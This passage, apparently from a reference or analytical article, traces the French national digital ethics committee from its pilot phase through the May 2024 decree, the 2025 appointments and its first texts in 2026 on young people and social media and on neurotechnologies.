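The pilot committee was still officially a trial when it hurried to finish its opinion on generative AI in 2023. According to *L’éthique numérique* (2025), a handbook published by Ellipses, it had been set up for two years and then renewed. It lasted almost four and a half years in total.

Under the original plan, the CCNE would have drawn its conclusions in early 2021. By then, the pilot committee had not answered any of the Prime Minister's three referrals. There was little to judge apart from the Covid-19 texts, which is probably one reason the trial continued.

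In late 2021, Delfraissy wrote in his foreword to the book edited by Germain and colleagues that almost two years of work had completely confirmed the value of such a committee. He was not a neutral judge, since he had set up the committee and belonged to it.

The government had a design for a permanent body well before it created one. By April 2023, the OECD's database of national AI policies had an entry for a *National Consultative Committee on Digital Ethics and AI*, with a start date of 2022. Under this design, the Prime Minister would have named 22 qualified people, including at least one philosopher, one lawyer, one sociologist and one economist. The entry lists almost the same missions as the later decree, but that version of the committee was never created. President Emmanuel Macron said in a 2023 speech that the committee would become permanent and independent, and the decree followed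 on 23 May 2024, more than three years after the planned review.

### The members' manifesto

The members had made their own case for a permanent committee in a manifesto, which they signed after two years of work and printed at the end of the 2022 book. The CCNE published it in English as the *Manifesto for digital ethics*.

They began by arguing that digital technology raises ethical questions at any moment of an ordinary day, whereas some ethical questions about science concern particular moments of life, such as procreation or death. Each new use can also change how people understand privacy, transparency or freedom of thought. If they are right, a single report from a committee that then dissolved would soon be out of date.

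Their other main reason was political. They wrote that large technology companies compete with states in many traditional state functions and encroach on the democratic process. They wanted a national committee to help citizens, especially the most vulnerable, judge these changes for themselves, and to advise the people who design, sell, regulate and use the technology.

They concluded from their own experience that such a committee should offer a frame of reference for looking ahead. Its work should draw on several disciplines and be accessible, independent, visible and useful, and it should contribute to debate in Europe and beyond.

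The manifesto makes a better case for making the committee permanent than for any particular kind of independence. The members called several times for an independent committee but didn't say who should choose its members or pay for its staff. The government decided both in 2024 and gave ministers a role in choosing the members.

### The decree of May 2024

Decree 2024-463 tasks the permanent committee with advising on the ethical questions raised by advances in digital science, technology and uses, including their possible social, economic, environmental and educational effects. The pilot committee, by contrast, had left economic issues out of its opinion on generative AI.

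The CCNEN's *Création du C.C.N.E. du Numérique* (2024) lists the means: reference documents, opinions, recommendations, work to raise awareness, public debates and exchanges with similar bodies abroad. The committee has a president and 20 members, with equal numbers of women and men. They serve for three years and can serve a second term. The seats fall into four groups:

- one member each from the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases
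- ten people qualified in digital ethics, seven of them proposed by ministers
- six people from scientific research with digital expertise
- two people from civil society, one proposed by the Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), where employers, unions and associations sit, and the other by the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman

According to the Ellipses handbook, the President of the Republic, the Prime Minister, other members of the government and the presidents of both houses of parliament may refer questions to the committee. Universities, public institutions and recognised foundations may also do so if their work concerns research or digital technology. Anyone else may send in a question, but the committee decides whether to take it up as a self-referral.

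The CCNE still hosts the permanent committee. In a press release of 27 May 2024, it promised administrative, technical and logistical support, and joint opinions on shared subjects. A budget annex for 2026 on the Assemblée nationale's website lists the permanent committee with 21 members and apparently no costs of its own, which would fit a body of volunteers who rely on another committee's staff.

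| Rule | Pilot committee | Permanent committee |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Prime Minister's letter, July 2019 | Decree of 23 May 2024 |
| Size | 27, including the director | 20, plus the president |
| Choice of members | CCNE, at the Prime Minister's request | Prime Minister appoints 18 on proposals from ministers and institutions; the two courts name one each |
| Head | Director, under the CCNE's auspices | President, appointed by the President of the Republic |
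| Term | Two years at first, then extended | Three years, renewable once |
| Women and men | 11 women and 16 men at the start | Equal numbers required among the 20 |
| Self-referral | Yes | Yes, including on questions from the public |
| Link with the CCNE | Placed under its auspices | Administrative and financial attachment; joint opinions |

The main change is who chooses the members. The 2022 design would have guaranteed seats for certain disciplines, but the decree mostly guarantees seats to institutions, so the mix of disciplines depends on the people they propose.

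### Fifteen months to fill the seats

In May 2024 the committee announced that its president and members would be named soon. Macron appointed Kirchner by decree on 25 February 2025, nine months after the committee's creation, and the CCNEN announced the appointment the next day. By then Kirchner was also on the ethics and scientific committee of Viginum, the state service that monitors online debate for foreign interference.

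The vice-president of the Conseil d'État chose Jean-Luc Sauron as a member on 1 April 2025, and the first president of the Cour de cassation chose Sandrine Zientara on 15 May. Prime Minister François Bayrou appointed the other 18 members on 4 September, in the *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique* (2025), published in the *Journal officiel*. The table combines the decree with the occupations given in the CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d’éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025).

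| Proposed by | Member | Occupation | On the pilot committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital affairs minister | Alexei Grinbaum | Philosopher and physicist, CEA | Yes |
| Interior security minister | Éric Germain | Historian and anthropologist of religions | Yes |
| Research minister | Catherine Tessier | Researcher, ONERA | Yes |
| Labour minister | Sylvie Joseph | Board member, La Poste group | No |
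| Health minister | Brigitte Seroussi | Professor of medical informatics | No |
| Culture minister | Célia Zolynski | Law professor | Yes |
| Education minister | Raja Chatila | Emeritus professor of robotics | Yes |
| Académie des sciences | Francis Bach | Researcher, Inria | No |
| Académie des technologies | Nicolas Curien | Economist of digital technology | No |
| Inria | Mireille Régnier | Researcher, Inria | No |
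| CNRS | Annabelle Collin | Mathematics professor | No |
| France Universités | Yassine Lakhnech | University president | No |
| Conférence des grandes écoles | Ons Jelassi | Head of executive education, Télécom Paris | No |
| CCNE | Emmanuel Didier | Sociologist, CNRS | No |
| CNIL | Fabien Tarissan | Computer scientist, CNRS | No |
| Conseil national du numérique | Serena Villata | Computer scientist, CNRS | Yes |
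| CESE | Marianne Tordeux-Bitker | Public affairs director of a mutual insurer | No |
| Défenseur des droits | Yannick Meneceur | Magistrate | No |
| None (named by the Conseil d'État) | Jean-Luc Sauron | Member of the Conseil d'État | No |
| None (named by the Cour de cassation) | Sandrine Zientara | Presiding judge | No |

Fifteen months passed between the creation of the committee and the appointment of all its members. The announcements give no reason. Seven ministers and eleven institutions had to propose names, and France changed prime minister twice in the meantime, so some delay was likely. As a result, the committee had neither a president nor members when France hosted an international summit on AI in Paris in February 2025.

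The permanent committee replaced most of the pilot's members but kept much of its drafting experience. Seven of its 21 members, including Kirchner, had served on the pilot committee. Nine people had been rapporteurs on the seven pilot texts from 2020 to 2023 described above. Six of them are on the permanent committee, including Didier, who had not been a member of the pilot. The other three, Laurence Devillers, Christine Froidevaux and Laure Coulombel, did not return, nor did Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, Jérôme Perrin or Caroline Martin.

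The balance of professions changed less. Including Kirchner, 14 of the 21 (67%) work or have worked mainly in research and higher education, compared with 63% on the pilot committee. Civil society now has two reserved seats, but they went to an insurer's public affairs director and a magistrate, neither of whom is listed as coming from a consumer or patients' group. The labour minister proposed Joseph, who has the clearest link to organised workers as a member of the CFDT trade union's working group on digital technology and AI.

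Kirchner's three-year term runs to February 2028. His time at the pilot does not count toward the limit of two terms, so he could serve a second one, which would bring his time leading the two committees to about ten and a half years.

### How independent the committee is

Ministers proposed seven of the 20 members and the head of state chose the committee's president, so the government cannot fill a majority of seats with its own candidates. It has no say over the two members the courts name. The government still has more influence than it had in 2019, when the Prime Minister left the formation of the pilot committee to the CCNE, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

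Five of the seven candidates the ministers proposed had served on the pilot committee. Two of them, Chatila and Tessier, had led the opinion on automated vehicles, which questioned the usual arguments for a technology the state was promoting, so the ministers were probably not looking for docile advisers.

The renewable term is a more serious concern. A member who hopes for a second term has a reason not to annoy the minister or institution whose support they may need again. That reason disappears in the second term, which must be their last. A single, longer term would have avoided the problem.

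Some members have ties to research bodies or regulators with interests of their own. Inria proposed Régnier, who works there and chairs its ethics committee, the COERLE, which Kirchner once led. Bach also works at Inria and Kirchner is an emeritus researcher there, so three of the 21 members have ties to an institute that has built digital tools for the state, such as StopCovid. Tarissan also sits on the CNIL, so he may take part in opinions on practices that the CNIL regulates.

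The committee says, however, that its members are unpaid and act in full independence of the institutions that proposed them. Fixed terms and the variety of proposers partly support this claim. Members can also choose to examine a subject that ministers would rather avoid. But the announcements mention no rule on dismissal and no public declarations of interests, which would make the members' independence easier to check.

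The permanent committee has a weaker legal basis than its host, the CCNE. The Public Health Code provides for the CCNE, whereas the permanent committee depends on a decree, which a government can change or repeal without a vote in parliament. Even the CCNE is not on the list of independent authorities in a 2017 law, although it describes itself as independent, as Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz note in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l’année 2024*. Ministers also propose some of its members (*Décret du 14 mai 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d’éthique*, 2025).

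The way the committee's purpose was presented also changed. The members addressed their manifesto above all to citizens. The announcement of Kirchner's appointment linked it to France's ambition to become a major player in AI, and Delfraissy called ethics a lever of "influence and sovereignty". Kirchner said that digital ethics promotes trust, social cohesion and competitiveness. In the 2022 book, Germain had warned against ethics used as marketing to reassure people. A committee that expects ethics to help competitiveness may find it harder to tell companies to stop, although this committee's first texts recommended firm limits.

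### The first texts, in 2026

Little about the permanent committee's work is public beyond two texts it wrote with the CCNE. The CCNE's website links to a separate site for the permanent committee, so there may be other texts.

The first was a declaration of 23 February, *Les jeunes face aux réseaux sociaux numériques* (2026). The European Commission had just preliminarily concluded that TikTok's addictive design broke EU law. The two committees drew on recent reports by France's media regulator and its health safety agency, and cited the finding that more than four in five people aged 11 to 17 use at least one large platform every day.

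The committees argued that responsibility for safer design should rest only with designers, not with users or parents. States could require protective default settings for young people and simple controls over recommendations. They extended their criticism of addictive design to generative AI and AI "companions". The committees did not propose a minimum age, because they saw a conflict between protecting young people and letting them gradually become independent.

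The second text was a full opinion on neurotechnologies, devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. The committees announced it on 7 April in *Interfaces cerveau-machine et autres neurotechnologies numériques* (2026). It is number 150 in the CCNE's series and number 10 in the permanent committee's. The pilot had produced nine opinions, so the permanent committee evidently continued the pilot's numbering, and this was its own first opinion. It came seven months after the members' appointment and almost two years after the decree.

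Each committee supplied a rapporteur: Tessier for the permanent committee and the neurologist Jean-Antoine Girault for the CCNE. They recommended:

- banning invasive devices except for medical purposes
- treating neural data as sensitive personal data and requiring explicit, informed consent for its use
- preventing discrimination based on such data, especially at work
- giving children and adolescents specific protection

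They also asked for the subject to be included in the 2026 national consultation on bioethics and considered in the next revision of the bioethics law. This gave the opinion a definite route into legislation, which the pilot committee's call for a debate on deadbots had lacked.

Neither announcement mentions a referral or a call for contributions, so it is too early to say whether the wider referral rules have brought in new questions or whether the committee consults the public more than the pilot did. Kirchner was still president in April 2026, and neither announcement mentions a change of members.

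On 4 December 2026 the Élysée's *Proposition de nomination d’Hervé Chneiweiss comme président* (2026) put forward Chneiweiss to succeed Delfraissy as president of the CCNE, which hosts the permanent committee. Committees of both houses of parliament must give their view before Macron can appoint him. The CCNE's president matters to the permanent committee because he proposes one of its members and heads the body that provides its support.
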